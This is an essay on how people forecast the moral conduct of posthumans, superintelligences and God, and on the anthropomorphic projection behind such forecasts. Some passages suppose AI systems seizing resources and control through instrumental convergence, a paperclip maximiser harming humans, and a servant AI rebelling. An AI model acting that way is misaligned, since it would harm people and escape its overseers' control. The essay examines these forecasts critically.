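# Predicting the moral attitudes of posthumans and superintelligences, and the problem of anthropomorphism

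## What is being predicted, and when a prediction is anthropomorphic

Writers on the future of technology often predict how minds far more capable than ours would treat us. Theologians have argued for much longer about how God would. Neither group can watch the mind in question at work, so they usually start from the moral agents they know well, human beings, and ask what a decent one would do with that much power. Three predictions show the pattern:

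- Posthumans would not simulate people who suffer.
- A superintelligence would be too wise to harm us.
- A good God would not permit a child's agony.

The prediction about posthumans comes from the debate over whether we live in a computer simulation. Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, argues that a civilisation able to simulate a universe would not inflict needless suffering on its inhabitants, so our world, which is full of such suffering, is probably not a simulation. One version of the prediction about superintelligence, from *The Superwisdom Thesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that "superwisdom" will preserve humanity because it will recognise our value. The claim about God is a premise in the problem of evil, the argument from suffering against God's existence. Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, mentions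 a case that philosophers use, that of Dominick Calhoun, a four-year-old who died after his mother's boyfriend beat and burned him.

The reasoning is the same each time. A decent human with this power would not do such a thing, and the greater mind is at least as good as a decent human, so it would not do it either. Nearly all the difficulty is in the second premise.

### Which minds

A posthuman is a being descended from or made by humans, with capacities far exceeding ours, though the word has been used in several senses. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) requires at least one "general central capacity" (healthspan, cognition or emotion) far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology. Someone who stayed fit for five hundred years but was otherwise ordinary would qualify, even if their morals had not changed. Bostrom does imagine a posthuman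 of 170 who helps people in misfortune and volunteers to reduce the suffering of wild animals, but he offers this as one possibility among many. Facal's simulators fit the word loosely, since he extends his forecast to any cooperative civilisation with the necessary computers. He cannot appeal to descent from us for simulators with no human ancestors.

A superintelligence is a mind that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which excelled only at chess, and the scientific community, which is not integrated enough to count as a single intellect. His definition includes "general wisdom" among the fields where a superintelligence would excel. If wisdom includes caring about others, then a superintelligence is "too wise to harm us" by definition, and the open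 question is whether anyone will build a mind that meets the definition. The categories of posthuman and superintelligence also overlap. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) that superintelligent AI might itself be our posthuman descendants.

God, in the classical conception, is by definition wholly good as well as all-powerful and all-knowing, but the goodness of posthumans and superintelligences has to be argued for. In *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, Gualeni (2021) proposes the posthuman morality hypothesis, which holds that a technologically advanced civilisation is also likely to be morally advanced. He compares it to perfect being theology, which works out God's attributes from the idea of a perfect being. The comparison is apt but a little awkward for him, because perfection plausibly includes goodness and technological maturity does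 not obviously do so. He therefore has to extrapolate from the concern that some scholars now show for artificial beings. He also sets aside careless and sadistic creators as philosophically uninteresting, so his article doesn't help estimate how likely they are.

### Three claims in one

Someone who says that a greater mind "shares our morality" is making three claims: that it holds our moral beliefs, that those beliefs move it to act, and that its moral circle, the set of beings whose interests it counts as mattering, includes us. A mind's moral attitudes are its moral beliefs, its motivation to act on them, and its moral circle.

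Suppose a posthuman historian is deciding whether to run an ancestor simulation of the Black Death, that is, a simulation of its civilisation's own past, detailed enough to contain conscious people. The historian might agree with us that causing needless agony is wrong, but not be moved by that belief, and think that only flesh-and-blood people can be wronged. Or it might always follow its conscience, but have a conscience that forbids only letting the past be lost and gives no weight to simulated peasants. Or it might regard the peasants as its full moral equals, but believe that agony ennobles whoever undergoes it and pay little attention to its own moral opinions. All three historians run the simulation. The first shares our moral belief, the second is motivated to act on its own morality, and the third includes simulated people in the scope of its morality, so belief, motivation and scope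 can each be present without the other two.

An argument from shared morality to restraint therefore needs all three claims, and the probability that all three are true cannot be higher than that of the least probable one. Someone who gives each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all three together about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Forecasters tend to argue for one claim about moral belief, motivation or scope and assume the others. Bostrom is an exception. He allows that a superintelligence could easily surpass us in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but adds that its original motivations would be up to its designers. Danaher has some sympathy for the view that intelligence and benevolence go together. If there are objective moral truths, he writes, more intelligent beings are more likely to "discover and act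 upon" them. But acting on a moral truth requires motivation as well as belief, and that needs its own argument. *The Superwisdom Thesis* makes the same jump, from recognising our value to preserving us. Even a being with sound moral beliefs and the motivation to act on them may apply them too narrowly. For example, a person can hate cruelty and act on that hatred without ever thinking of farmed fish. *Moral circle expansion* (Anthis and Paez, 2021) starts from the observation that many sentient beings suffer serious harm because they lack moral consideration.

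One can also predict the conduct without any of the three. Harris argues in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that posthumans would probably refrain from simulating conscious people out of fear for themselves. If they cannot rule out that they are simulated, they must consider that any simulation they run would use computing power in the world that hosts them. If they or their creations run too many, the host computers may fail, or the hosts may protect themselves by ending the simulation the posthumans live in. Harris expects this danger to matter even to simulators who are indifferent to ethics. If that is right, the first prediction on the list could be true even of callous posthumans, so their restraint would not be evidence of kindness.

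### When a likeness has no ground

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something that is not human. Psychologists find that people anthropomorphize many things; *Advocating Mindful Anthropomorphism* lists animals, devices, inanimate objects, nature and supernatural beings. The primatologist Frans de Waal traces criticism of anthropomorphism to the ancient Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who mocked Homer's all too human gods by suggesting that horses, if they could draw, would draw gods that looked like horses.

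Likeness to humans does not in itself make an attribution wrong, though people often use "anthropomorphic" as an accusation. An attribution is unjustified when its only ground is that humans have the trait. *Are we in anthropodenial?* (de Waal, 1997) has good examples of both unjustified and justified attributions. A visitor who sees a rhesus monkey grin may suppose that it is delighted, because a grinning human would be. Primatologists who have watched rhesus monkeys for many hours know that they bare their teeth when intimidated, so the grin is a sign of submission. Georgia, a chimpanzee at the Yerkes primate centre, would fill her mouth with water when she saw visitors coming, wait for minutes with her lips closed, and then spray them. De Waal's grounds for thinking that she intended to surprise them are the waiting, her close kinship with humans, and an occasion when he pointed at her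 and told her that he had seen her, and she stepped back and swallowed most of the water. He treats such attributions as hypotheses from which to derive predictions and test them.

Compare *Solace*, an essay that expects superintelligence to be kind partly because exceptionally gifted children often show deep concern for justice and for other people. Take the finding about children as correct. Gifted children still have human brains, human parents and human social emotions, and they differ from other children mainly in how clever they are. Their compassion may show what high intelligence does to a creature that is already equipped to care. It cannot show what intelligence does without that equipment. (*Solace* also points to the behaviour of large language models, which is a different kind of ground and needs a test of its own.)

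Fearful forecasts can also be anthropomorphic. One is that a superintelligence made to serve us would resent it and rebel. Bostrom remarks that humans are rarely willing slaves, but he finds nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which has no wish to free itself. Cook (2026), in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, writes that a superintelligence would have goals we cannot begin to fathom, but in the next sentence thinks it wise to assume that it would regard us about as we regard ants or spiders. This assumption attributes to a superintelligence the attitude that humans have toward lesser creatures. The attribution is unjustified but could still be true, and other arguments for alarm do not depend on it. One is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources.

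De Waal coined "anthropodenial" in a 1997 article for the opposite error, blindness to the humanlike characteristics of other animals or to the animal-like characteristics of ourselves. More generally, it means refusing to attribute a human-like trait when there is good evidence for it. His main case is Binti Jua, a gorilla at Brookfield Zoo near Chicago. When a three-year-old boy fell about twenty feet into the enclosure, she picked him up, cradled him and carried him to a door. Some scientists attributed this to confused maternal instinct, noting that people had raised her and had used a stuffed animal to teach her parenting. De Waal answers that nobody raises such doubts about a person who rescues an injured dog, whatever that person's upbringing, and that a gorilla with her own infant on her back was unlikely to mistake a boy in sneakers for a baby gorilla.

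His defence of Binti depends heavily on kinship. If two closely related species act alike, he argues, the simplest assumption is that similar processes produce the acts. He later made this into a rule, which *As Smart Emotional Apes We're Not Alone So Let's Get Over It* quotes: the closer a species is to us, the greater the danger of anthropodenial, and the more distant it is, the greater the danger of anthropomorphism. If we applied the rule to the minds discussed here, we would worry more about anthropodenial with an enhanced human and more about anthropomorphism with a machine designed from scratch. Under the rule, it is unclear which danger is greater with a machine that has no human ancestors but learned from human writing.

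Denial can happen with machines as well. Rathkopf and Millière's *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* describes two forms of it. One is to overlook a side factor that prevents a language model from displaying a competence it has. The other is to dismiss a model's method as not genuine competence because humans do the task differently. The paper is about cognitive capacities, but people could make a similar mistake about moral ones, for example by ruling out real concern for others in any mind whose concern arises by an unfamiliar mechanism.

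The general point that greater minds may be strange to us does not excuse denial either. In *Transhumanist Values* Bostrom observes that chimpanzees cannot grasp what it is like to be human, and that we may be equally unable to realistically picture posthuman concerns. That seems right about understanding, but prediction sometimes requires less, as when Georgia knew that her visitors would shriek without knowing anything about their philosophies.

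### Hidden reasons and different values

Inside the plague simulation, a child is dying in pain. The simulators can see her and could end the disease at once, but they do nothing. Two very different explanations fit their inaction.

They may share our values, including the value we place on this child's life, but have hidden reasons because they know relevant facts that we do not. Facal considers a possibility of this kind, in which the simulation has taught its makers how to prevent a pandemic in their own world. Or they may have different values, so that the child's pain does not matter to them, regardless of how much they or we know. Facal also considers the possibility that "they just don't care enough about our suffering to prevent it".

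Nobody at the bedside could tell whether the simulators had hidden reasons or different values. We could distinguish these in principle by asking whether we would still object if we knew every fact the simulators know. We would if their values differed from ours, but not if they only had hidden reasons. Facal replies to the pandemic story that the makers could have filled their simulation with beings that feel nothing. Simulators who share our values would choose this if it taught them as much, while simulators who are indifferent to pain would choose it only if it took fewer resources.

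Some cases are mixed, including the pandemic story. Facal imagines that the simulators may be utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce and so let large gains in their world outweigh our losses. A reader who accepts such trades would withdraw the objection on learning the facts, but one who thinks that nobody may make a child suffer for the benefit of strangers would still object. The second reader would say that the simulators have different values. Whether a case involves different values or only different knowledge of the facts therefore depends on what we mean by "good".

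Different values and hidden reasons undermine a forecast at different points. If the greater mind had different values, the middle step would be false, because the mind would not be as good as a decent human. We can judge how likely that is by looking at where the mind came from and how its makers designed it. Hidden reasons would not make the mind less good, but they would prevent us from inferring any particular act from its goodness, since a wholly good mind might then do something that looks monstrous to us. To judge how likely that is, we ask how much we can know of what bears on the act. Sceptical theists hold that our failure to see God's reasons for permitting an evil is little or no evidence that there are none. They rely entirely on hidden reasons, which Danaher describes as "beyond our ken", and never suggest that God does not mind the evil. His example from the literature on AI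 risk, the paperclip maximiser, is a machine with different values. It makes as many paperclips as possible, no matter how many humans suffer, and has no hidden reason that would justify this to us.

People who confuse a mind's values with its knowledge make two opposite mistakes. One forecaster makes a good case that posthumans would share our values, then concludes that they would never run the plague. This ignores the possibility that they would know something we don't. Another says that a greater mind's reasons are beyond us, then concludes that it probably does not care about us. But our ignorance of its reasons is not, by itself, evidence about its values.

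### An order of judgement

Hopeful and fearful forecasts can go through the same steps:

1. Check for projection. If the only support for a forecast is that humans are like that, set it aside as unsupported, without concluding that it is false.
2. Fix what "good" means, because otherwise nobody can say what the greater mind is supposed to share with us, or what would count as its failing to.
3. Test each ground for likeness. The main candidates are inheritance from us, intelligence itself, and training on human writing, and a ground may support the claim about belief, for instance, while doing nothing for motivation or scope.
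4. Set the right degree of doubt, allowing for reasons that we cannot see. This has a price, because someone who declares a greater mind wholly unknowable has also given up any basis for trusting it.
5. Combine the results. The forecast needs several things to be true together, so moderate doubt about each can add up to a good deal of doubt about the whole.

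## Checking whether a forecast only describes the forecaster

The check for projection goes back at least to Xenophanes, a travelling Greek poet of the late sixth and early fifth centuries BCE, who joked that horses and oxen would draw gods that looked like themselves. The next fragment in *Xenophanes of Colophon* applies the point to people. Ethiopians say that their gods are dark and snub-nosed, and Thracians say that theirs have grey eyes and red hair. If descriptions of the gods vary with the worshippers' own appearance, the descriptions probably come from the worshippers rather than from any knowledge of the gods.

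Xenophanes also complained that Homer and Hesiod had given the gods theft, adultery and deceit, "matters of reproach and censure among men". He described his own greatest god as unlike mortals in body and thought, but he seems to have been sure that this god was good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xenophanes* infers that he objected to the poets because scandalous conduct would be incompatible with divine perfection. If so, he denied that the gods looked human but still held them to a human standard of conduct. Modern forecasters do something similar when they say that a superintelligence will be nothing like us but still expect it to be kind.

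### Why our own minds come to hand first

*On Seeing Human* (2007), by the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, explains anthropomorphism by three factors. The first is that we know human minds, especially our own, far better than any other kind. We draw on that knowledge first when something behaves like an agent, and correct for it only if we know enough about other kinds of mind to do so. The second is the wish to understand and predict what the thing will do, which grows when it is unpredictable or when a lot depends on it. The third is the wish for company, which makes lonely people more inclined to see a mind in a gadget or a pet. All three plausibly apply to a superintelligence, because nobody has met one, a lot may depend on what it does, and some people hope for a wise protector.

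People are also inclined to anthropomorphize language models because the models talk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and proposes the term "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. The term means perceiving a human-like mind in language that resembles what such a mind would produce, when the language is not enough evidence for one. Users of the early chatbot ELIZA credited it with understanding because of quite superficial cues. People may get this impression even when they know they are talking to a computer.

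Experience with language models may not correct a mistaken impression that they are conscious. In one survey that Freire and colleagues cite, people who used language models more often, and knew them better, were more willing to attribute some consciousness to them. This may partly be because people who sense a mind there come back more often. Conversation may also give poor feedback. Primatologists learned what a rhesus monkey's grin means by watching monkeys for many hours, and a monkey that retreats after grinning corrects an observer who misread the grin, whereas another hour of fluent conversation provides more of what caused the impression.

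The same review describes a modern counterpart to the Thracians, a study in which Spatola and colleagues showed people scenes of humans interacting with robots and asked how plausible they found various interpretations. Among East Asian participants, animistic beliefs (that objects or places can have a spirit) made people more inclined to attribute thought to the robot but had no effect on whether they attributed emotion. Among Western participants, these beliefs made people more inclined to attribute emotion but had no effect on whether they attributed thought. Nothing in the scenes explains this difference, so it must have come from the viewers.

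Freire and colleagues do not conclude that every attribution to a machine is mistaken. On morality, they distinguish performance from competence. A model may answer a moral question well by reproducing patterns from its training data, so a good answer does not show that it has the understanding or concern that would normally lie behind the same answer from a person. Evidence about what motivates AI systems has to come from elsewhere.

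### Whose opinions believers give to God

In *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric than estimates of other people's beliefs*, Epley, Converse and colleagues (2009) looked for projection where nobody can check the answer. For the first four of their seven studies, they surveyed Boston rail commuters, University of Chicago undergraduates and a nationally representative group of Americans online. Respondents gave their own view of an issue and estimated the views of God and of other people, including Bill Gates, George W. Bush and the average American. Respondents' own views consistently correlated more strongly with their estimates of God's views than with their estimates of other people's.

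A correlation doesn't show which way the influence runs, because believers may have taken their opinions from what they think God believes. So in two further studies the researchers shifted people's opinions and checked whether their estimates of God's opinions shifted too. In one, according to the University of Chicago's news summary (2009), participants gave their opinions before and after writing a speech for or against the death penalty and delivering it to a video camera, an exercise known to change the speaker's own opinion. Their estimates of God's view shifted with their own views more consistently than their estimates of other people's views did. In the last study, brain scans showed that thinking about God's beliefs activated areas associated with thinking about oneself more than thinking about another person's beliefs did. This is weaker evidence, since the same brain area can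 serve many kinds of reasoning.

Khan's blog post *Vox Dei* quotes a good reply to the speech experiment from David Killoren. Most believers think that God knows every moral truth, so a believer who becomes convinced that the death penalty is wrong would be irrational not to think that God agrees. Killoren compares God to a Dr Smith who knows everything about biology. Anyone who thinks that platypuses are not mammals should expect Dr Smith to agree, but Dr Smith is not their puppet, because they would change their mind if he told them otherwise. Khan still finds projection more likely, arguing that most people do not reason so elaborately.

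Killoren is right about consistency, but his reply gives a forecaster only limited support. Someone who is 70 per cent confident that the death penalty is wrong can consistently be 70 per cent confident that God condemns it, but she can't then cite God's agreement as a reason to be more confident. To make the same inference about a superintelligence, she also needs to show that it would know the moral truth, as God does by definition.

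Believers do not always attribute their own attitudes to God, either. Smith, Pasek and colleagues, in *Thinking About God Discourages Dehumanization of Religious Outgroups* (2022), report seven studies with 2,323 people, six of American Christians and one of Israeli Jews. In the first study, 374 Christians used a slider from animal to human to rate Christians, Muslims, Jews and atheists, and later rated the same groups as they thought God would. Across the studies in which people gave both ratings, they thought God would see members of other religions as more human than they themselves did, or would want them to see those members that way.

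This result is hard to explain if people project only the attitudes they already hold. They may instead be giving God the attitude they think they ought to have, or reporting what their churches teach, which a believer would count as evidence about God. Hopeful forecasts about posthumans resemble the projection of ideals more than the copying of attitudes. A forecaster who eats factory-farmed chicken may still expect posthumans to live up to the forecaster's own ideal of kindness to animals.

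### A God who answers one prayer at a time

People can also project human traits onto a mind while sincerely denying that it is anything like ours. Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, compared the concept of God that students professed with the one they used to follow a story. The 52 volunteers came from several religions and included many atheists and agnostics, whom the researchers asked to answer as if God existed. The experiment is therefore more about how people conceive of God than about believers.

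In the first study, 22 students heard eight stories of about a hundred words each. In one, a boy swimming alone in a river gets his leg caught between two rocks, and he prays. God is answering another prayer in another part of the world, but before long he pushes one of the rocks and the boy gets free. The students then had about two seconds per statement to say whether it was in the story. Of the 66 statements across all the stories, 44 concerned plain facts, such as that the boy was swimming alone. The other 22 gave God a limit that the story had not mentioned, such as that he had just finished answering the other prayer when he helped the boy, so the right answer was always no.

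*Anthropomorphism in god concepts* (Westh, 2011) reports that students were right about 86.2 per cent of the plain facts but only 38.8 per cent of the statements about God. Almost all of them had denied on a questionnaire that God has such limits. Barrett and Keil also found that making students more aware of their own theology changed how human the God they remembered was. Writing down what one believes about a mind before forecasting its behaviour may therefore help a little.

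Westh doubts that the experiment measures exactly what people cite it for. About half of the limits, such as being in one particular place, apply to any physical object, so a student who assumed them was not necessarily picturing a human. The wording of the stories may also have encouraged the errors, since "before long" can suggest that prayers wait in a queue. And none of the limits concerned God's moral attitudes. Even so, the students clearly did not apply their professed view of God when following the stories. Heiphetz and Lane (2016) review later work in which adults similarly separate God's mind from human minds when asked directly, but much less in their implicit responses. Cook may have done something similar when he called a superintelligence's goals unfathomable and, in the next sentence, gave it our attitude to ants.

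### The beetles that did not restrain themselves

Biologists have made the same kind of mistake about natural selection, which has no mind. Before 1966 a number of serious biologists, including Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee and J. L. Brereton, believed that predators restrain their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, uses their mistake as the main example in his blog post *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008), which explains why they made it. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* gives the fuller history.

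Selection between individuals will not produce this, because animals that hold back leave fewer descendants than animals that do not. The argument therefore had to rely on selection between groups. Suppose that foxes live in mostly isolated groups. A group that breeds with restraint is less likely to eat all its rabbits and starve, so it survives and sends colonists into the territory of groups that have died out. The difficulty is that unrestrained foxes in the same group eat the spared rabbits too. Restraint can spread only if

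C / B < F<sub>ST</sub>

where C is the cost of restraint to the fox that practises it, B is the benefit to its neighbours, and F<sub>ST</sub> is the average relatedness between a randomly chosen fox and a randomly chosen neighbour that benefits. If restraint costs a tenth of what it gives to others, for instance, relatedness has to be above 0.1.

The biologists' hypothesis was possible, but only under narrow conditions. Yudkowsky cites a simulation in which altruists and selfish animals both persisted. Altruism reduced an animal's fitness by 3 per cent, purely altruistic groups were twice as fit as purely selfish ones, groups had 25 members, and migrants from other groups replaced a fifth of the animals that died. When the group size doubled to 50, or the fitness loss rose to 6 per cent, selfish animals took over completely. In the wild, predators did not restrain their breeding, and populations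 of predators and prey crashed all the time.

In the 1970s Michael Wade created strong group selection in the laboratory, using the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. He repeatedly propagated the groups with the fewest beetles, and separately those with the most. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds, the beetles selected for small groups averaged 20 to a group and those selected for large groups averaged 178. Cannibalism rose in the beetles selected for small groups and fell in those selected for large ones. Yudkowsky writes that the adults in the small groups ate eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", though Goldsby and colleagues mention only the higher rate of cannibalism. A person who wanted smaller groups would probably have suggested having fewer young.

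Yudkowsky's explanation is that a brain searching for solutions goes straight to options that rank high by its own preferences and never considers most of the others. A biologist who wishes foxes well thinks of smaller litters and never considers foxes eating their neighbours' daughters, but natural selection has no such preferences.

Yudkowsky adds that no biologist openly argued that evolution would restrain the foxes because he would have done so himself. Yudkowsky thinks the biologists began with a picture of nature in harmony, looked for a mechanism that would produce it, and found group selection. According to him, people who hear that evolution doesn't work the way they do keep their conclusion and find a new argument for it. A reader who checks an argument for explicit appeals to human nature can therefore miss the projection.

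His account of the biologists' motives is the weakest part of the case. He infers it largely from what they failed to think of, but people often overlook possibilities for more ordinary reasons than wishful thinking. The beetle results were also more mixed than the anecdote suggests, because selection for large groups made the beetles gentler to one another. Goldsby and colleagues also found reproductive restraint in their own experiment, with self-replicating computer programs that competed in groups. In groups of mixed ancestry, programs from the lineages with the best-rewarded roles held back their reproduction, which let the other lineages survive beside them. Restraint does evolve under some conditions, but the biologists expected it in foxes without establishing that foxes lived under those conditions.

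Yudkowsky was open to a similar charge. A commenter on his post accused him of applying anthropomorphic optimism to human beings, since humans short of resources have often enslaved their neighbours instead of having fewer children. Yudkowsky replied that he had not meant that no human would think of the ugly option, and that anthropomorphism is usually "1st-World-o-morphism". This seems right, and it makes the problem worse, because a forecaster may mistake the attitudes of the people he knows for human nature.

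### Dominance and ants

Fearful forecasts need the same check, including the common one that machines cleverer than us will want to rule us. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun have both objected that the drive to dominate is found in our own lineage and is not a part of intelligence. Social primates compete for rank because high rank helped their ancestors get food and mates. LeCun has pointed to orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary and show little interest in dominating one another. A machine has no such ancestry, so a desire for dominance would have to come from somewhere else.

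The objection is strong against the idea that machines will crave rank, but instrumental convergence could lead a machine to take control without any such craving. As Yudkowsky says in reply to another comment, a machine that maximises paperclips and one that maximises cheesecake would both want to survive and capture resources, and each would prefer the other dead. A system trained on human writing might also have picked up the craving from us. Pinker and LeCun have removed one bad reason for expecting machines to seek power, but the claim that machines will be docile is a separate forecast and needs its own evidence.

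The ant analogy has two parts, a gap in ability and an attitude. The gap between a superintelligence and us might well be as large as the gap between us and ants. But the attitude is one that only some humans have toward ants. Jain monks sweep the ground ahead of them to avoid treading on insects. A Jain reasoning from the same gap would predict that a superintelligence will take care to avoid harming us, and an entomologist might expect it to study us with delight.

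We can restate the fear without ants, as the claim that a powerful agent will push us aside whenever we are in its way if it gives our interests no weight. This version doesn't depend on how humans feel about insects, but it still relies on the analogy's assumption that the agent will give our interests no weight, which the analogy cannot show.

### Changing the forecaster and keeping the evidence

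Xenophanes' comparison and the speech about the death penalty suggest testing whether a forecast would change if the forecaster's values changed but the evidence stayed the same. Anyone can do this by listing everything about the mind that the forecast relies on, such as where the mind came from, how its makers built it, what it has done so far and what dangers it faces. They can then give the list to someone with different values, real if possible and imaginary if not, and see whether that person would predict the same thing.

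| Forecast | A different forecaster with the same evidence | Does the forecast change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulators would not create a world with as much suffering as ours (Facal) | Someone who thinks that even a painful life is a gift | Yes. Good simulators would create many such worlds. |
| Posthumans would run few simulations, for fear of losing their own world (Harris) | Someone who does not care about simulated people | No |
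| A superintelligence would regard us as we regard ants (Cook) | A Jain monk | Yes. It would take care not to harm us. |
| Machines with very different goals would seek resources | Someone who admires the pursuit of wealth | No |

A forecast that changes under this test may still be defensible. Facal's forecast changes because it depends on the simulators being good by a particular standard, just as Killoren's believer relies on God knowing the moral truth. The test has uncovered a premise, and the forecaster should say what supports it. The forecast is projection if the only support is the forecaster's own conviction that decent beings are like that.

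A forecast that stays the same when we change the forecaster may still be projection, if it rests on something that every human forecaster we can imagine shares. Harris's forecast assumes that posthumans want their world to continue, which hardly any human would question. Similarly, very few people of any outlook would have proposed cannibalism in the beetle case. For values this widespread, we have to ask, following Xenophanes, what a nonhuman forecaster such as an ox would have predicted, because replacing one human with another is not enough.

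Explaining why someone holds a belief does not refute it. Yudkowsky grants that it does not become dark outside because the world's stupidest person says the sun is shining. Someone who expects posthumans to be merciful because he is merciful himself may be right. When his forecast fails the test, we should stop counting his conviction as evidence and use the probability that the other evidence supports.

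How low that is depends partly on how specific the forecast was. Restrained breeding was one of many possible responses to scarcity, so without a good argument it deserved little credence. The forecast that posthumans would allow needless suffering has only one alternative, that they would not, and discrediting an argument for either does not make the other more likely. The same is true of fearful forecasts. If someone expects machines to be tyrants because he once had a tyrannical boss, that is not a reason to expect machines to be kind.

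## Deciding what "good" means when said of God or of a greater mind

Two people can agree that the makers of a simulated world are good and still expect them to do opposite things, if one person thinks that even a painful life is a gift and the other doesn't. So before asking whether a greater mind is good, we have to settle what "good" means when we apply it to something that isn't human.

Theologians have long faced a dilemma about what "good" means when said of God. Suppose a priest tells the parents of a dying child that God is good. If he means what he would mean in calling a nurse good, the parents can expect God to cure the child if he can, unless he has a very strong reason not to. The priest's claim can then turn out false, and he may have no better ground for it than that the best people he knows would act that way. If he means something else and cannot say what, the parents can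 expect nothing in particular, because God will count as "good" whether the child lives or dies.

Both halves of the dilemma need a qualification. We can judge a nonhuman mind by a human standard without assuming that the mind is like ours. And we can predict nothing from an unfamiliar sense of "good" only until someone defines it. If someone calls a superintelligence good and means that it maximises total pleasure, we can predict a fair amount about it, including some things we would hate.

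### Saying only what God is not

The twelfth-century Jewish philosopher Maimonides held in his *Guide for the Perplexed* that words applied to God keep almost none of their human meaning. We know that God exists, he argues, but not what God is, so no positive description of God's nature can be true. Statements that seem to describe God's nature instead describe the quality of his actions or deny that he has some defect. "God lives" means that God is not dead. Saying that God has power, wisdom and will means that he is not feeble, ignorant or hasty, and that he does not abandon his creatures.

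Denials can still inform us. Maimonides imagines asking what is in a house. If we are told that it is neither a plant nor a mineral, we learn that it is a living being, though not which kind. The answer is useful because we started with a short list of what could be in the house. A forecaster could also narrow down a superintelligence by ruling out, for instance, envy or fear of old age, but nobody has a short list of possible minds to start from.

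Maimonides also means his denials in an unusual way. He compares them to "This wall does not see", which is true of something that could never have seen. A wall is not cruel in the same sense, but that is no reason to trust it with a child. He takes the claim that God does not abandon his creatures to mean that they keep a certain order and that God does not produce them aimlessly. An epidemic that follows regular laws and serves some purpose seems consistent with that.

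Descriptions of actions look more useful to a forecaster because we can observe actions, but "merciful" then only sums up what a being has done. To predict that it will be merciful in the future, we have to assume that something in it will keep producing merciful acts, and Maimonides rules out this kind of positive claim about God's nature. His ban doesn't cover AI systems, so people who study one can look for whatever in it produces its behaviour.

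### Likeness without sameness

A century later, Thomas Aquinas thought that Maimonides had left believers able to say too little about God. In *Question 13. The names of God*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he rejects both the theory of denials and the theory that "God is good" means only that God causes good things. He points out that God also causes bodies, so on the second theory we could equally say that God is a body. He adds that people who say God lives mean more than that God differs from lifeless things.

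Aquinas also denies that words like "wise" are univocal, meaning that they have exactly the same sense for God and for people. Wisdom in a person is distinct from that person's power and existence, but he thinks nothing in God is distinct in this way. He thinks the senses can't be unrelated either, as when we call both an animal and a fish a "dog", because every argument from creatures to God would then commit the fallacy of equivocation, changing the sense of a word halfway through.

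His alternative is analogy. We call an animal healthy, and we also call medicine healthy because it causes the animal's health, and urine healthy because it is a sign of it. The senses differ, but all refer to the animal's health. Aquinas similarly holds that goodness exists in God "in a more excellent way" and causes human goodness, which is an imperfect likeness of it. We learn the word "good" from creatures, but the goodness it signifies belongs first to God.

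He also distinguishes words that can apply to God literally from words that can apply only as metaphors. The meaning of "stone" includes being material, so we can call God a stone only as a metaphor. "Good" and "living" name perfections without implying the limits of a created thing, so they can apply literally. We can sort moral words for machines the same way. Courage, as most people understand it, involves mastering fear, so a mind without fear could be courageous only metaphorically. Fairness does not obviously require any particular human feeling, so a machine might literally be fair.

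Analogy gives "good" some meaning when said of God, but it is hard to predict much from it. A healthy medicine does not eat well and run about as a healthy animal does, and we know what to expect of the medicine only because we know how it is related to the animal's health. Aquinas believes he knows the corresponding relation for God, which is that God made all creatures and already contains every perfection found in them. Forecasters have no relation this strong to rely on for greater minds. Simulators might have made us, but they could lack our virtues, just as a novelist can invent a saint without being one. We would be the makers of a superintelligence, and whether it resembles us depends on how we make it. Even for God, the analogy does not settle whether a more excellent goodness would include curing the child.

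### Cleanthes, Demea and Philo

In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), two believers disagree about whether God's mind resembles ours. Cleanthes argues that the world resembles a machine, so its author must somewhat resemble a human mind, though with much larger faculties. Demea holds that God's nature is incomprehensible and that likening it to ours is degrading. The sceptic Philo sides with Demea for most of the conversation.

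Philo attacks the analogy by arguing that each difference between two cases weakens an inference from one to the other. If we have seen blood circulate in some people, we are sure that it circulates in others. Seeing it circulate in frogs and fishes gives us a strong presumption that it also does so in humans. But people who inferred from animals that sap circulates in plants were wrong. Philo also doubts that we have any reasonable ground for supposing that the inhabitants of other planets have anything like human thought.

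Demea makes the same point about feelings. He says that gratitude, resentment, love, pity and envy suit the human situation and help keep us alive and active, so it is unreasonable to attribute them to a being in a quite different situation. Pinker and LeCun used much the same argument against the forecast that machines will want to dominate us. Anyone who accepts their argument also has to accept that we can't assume machines will feel pity.

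Cleanthes replies that Demea, in denying that God resembles us, has made him nothing at all. He asks how "mystics" who call God wholly incomprehensible differ from atheists who say that the first cause is unknown. He argues that a being without successive thoughts, will, love or hatred "is no mind at all". The same objection applies to forecasters who say that a superintelligence will think nothing like us but will care about people.

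Later Philo turns to suffering and asks in what respect God's mercy resembles the mercy of men. Cleanthes says that if we give up the comparison with humans, we have no conception of what we are worshipping, but if we keep it, we can never reconcile the evil in the world with infinite attributes. He suggests keeping the human meaning of "good" and giving up the infinity. A God who was finite, though far greater than us, might have to accept a lesser evil to avoid a greater one. This solution is hard for a traditional believer to accept, but forecasters can adopt it easily because everyone already takes posthumans to be finite. A kind simulator might allow some suffering because it had no better way to achieve something important.

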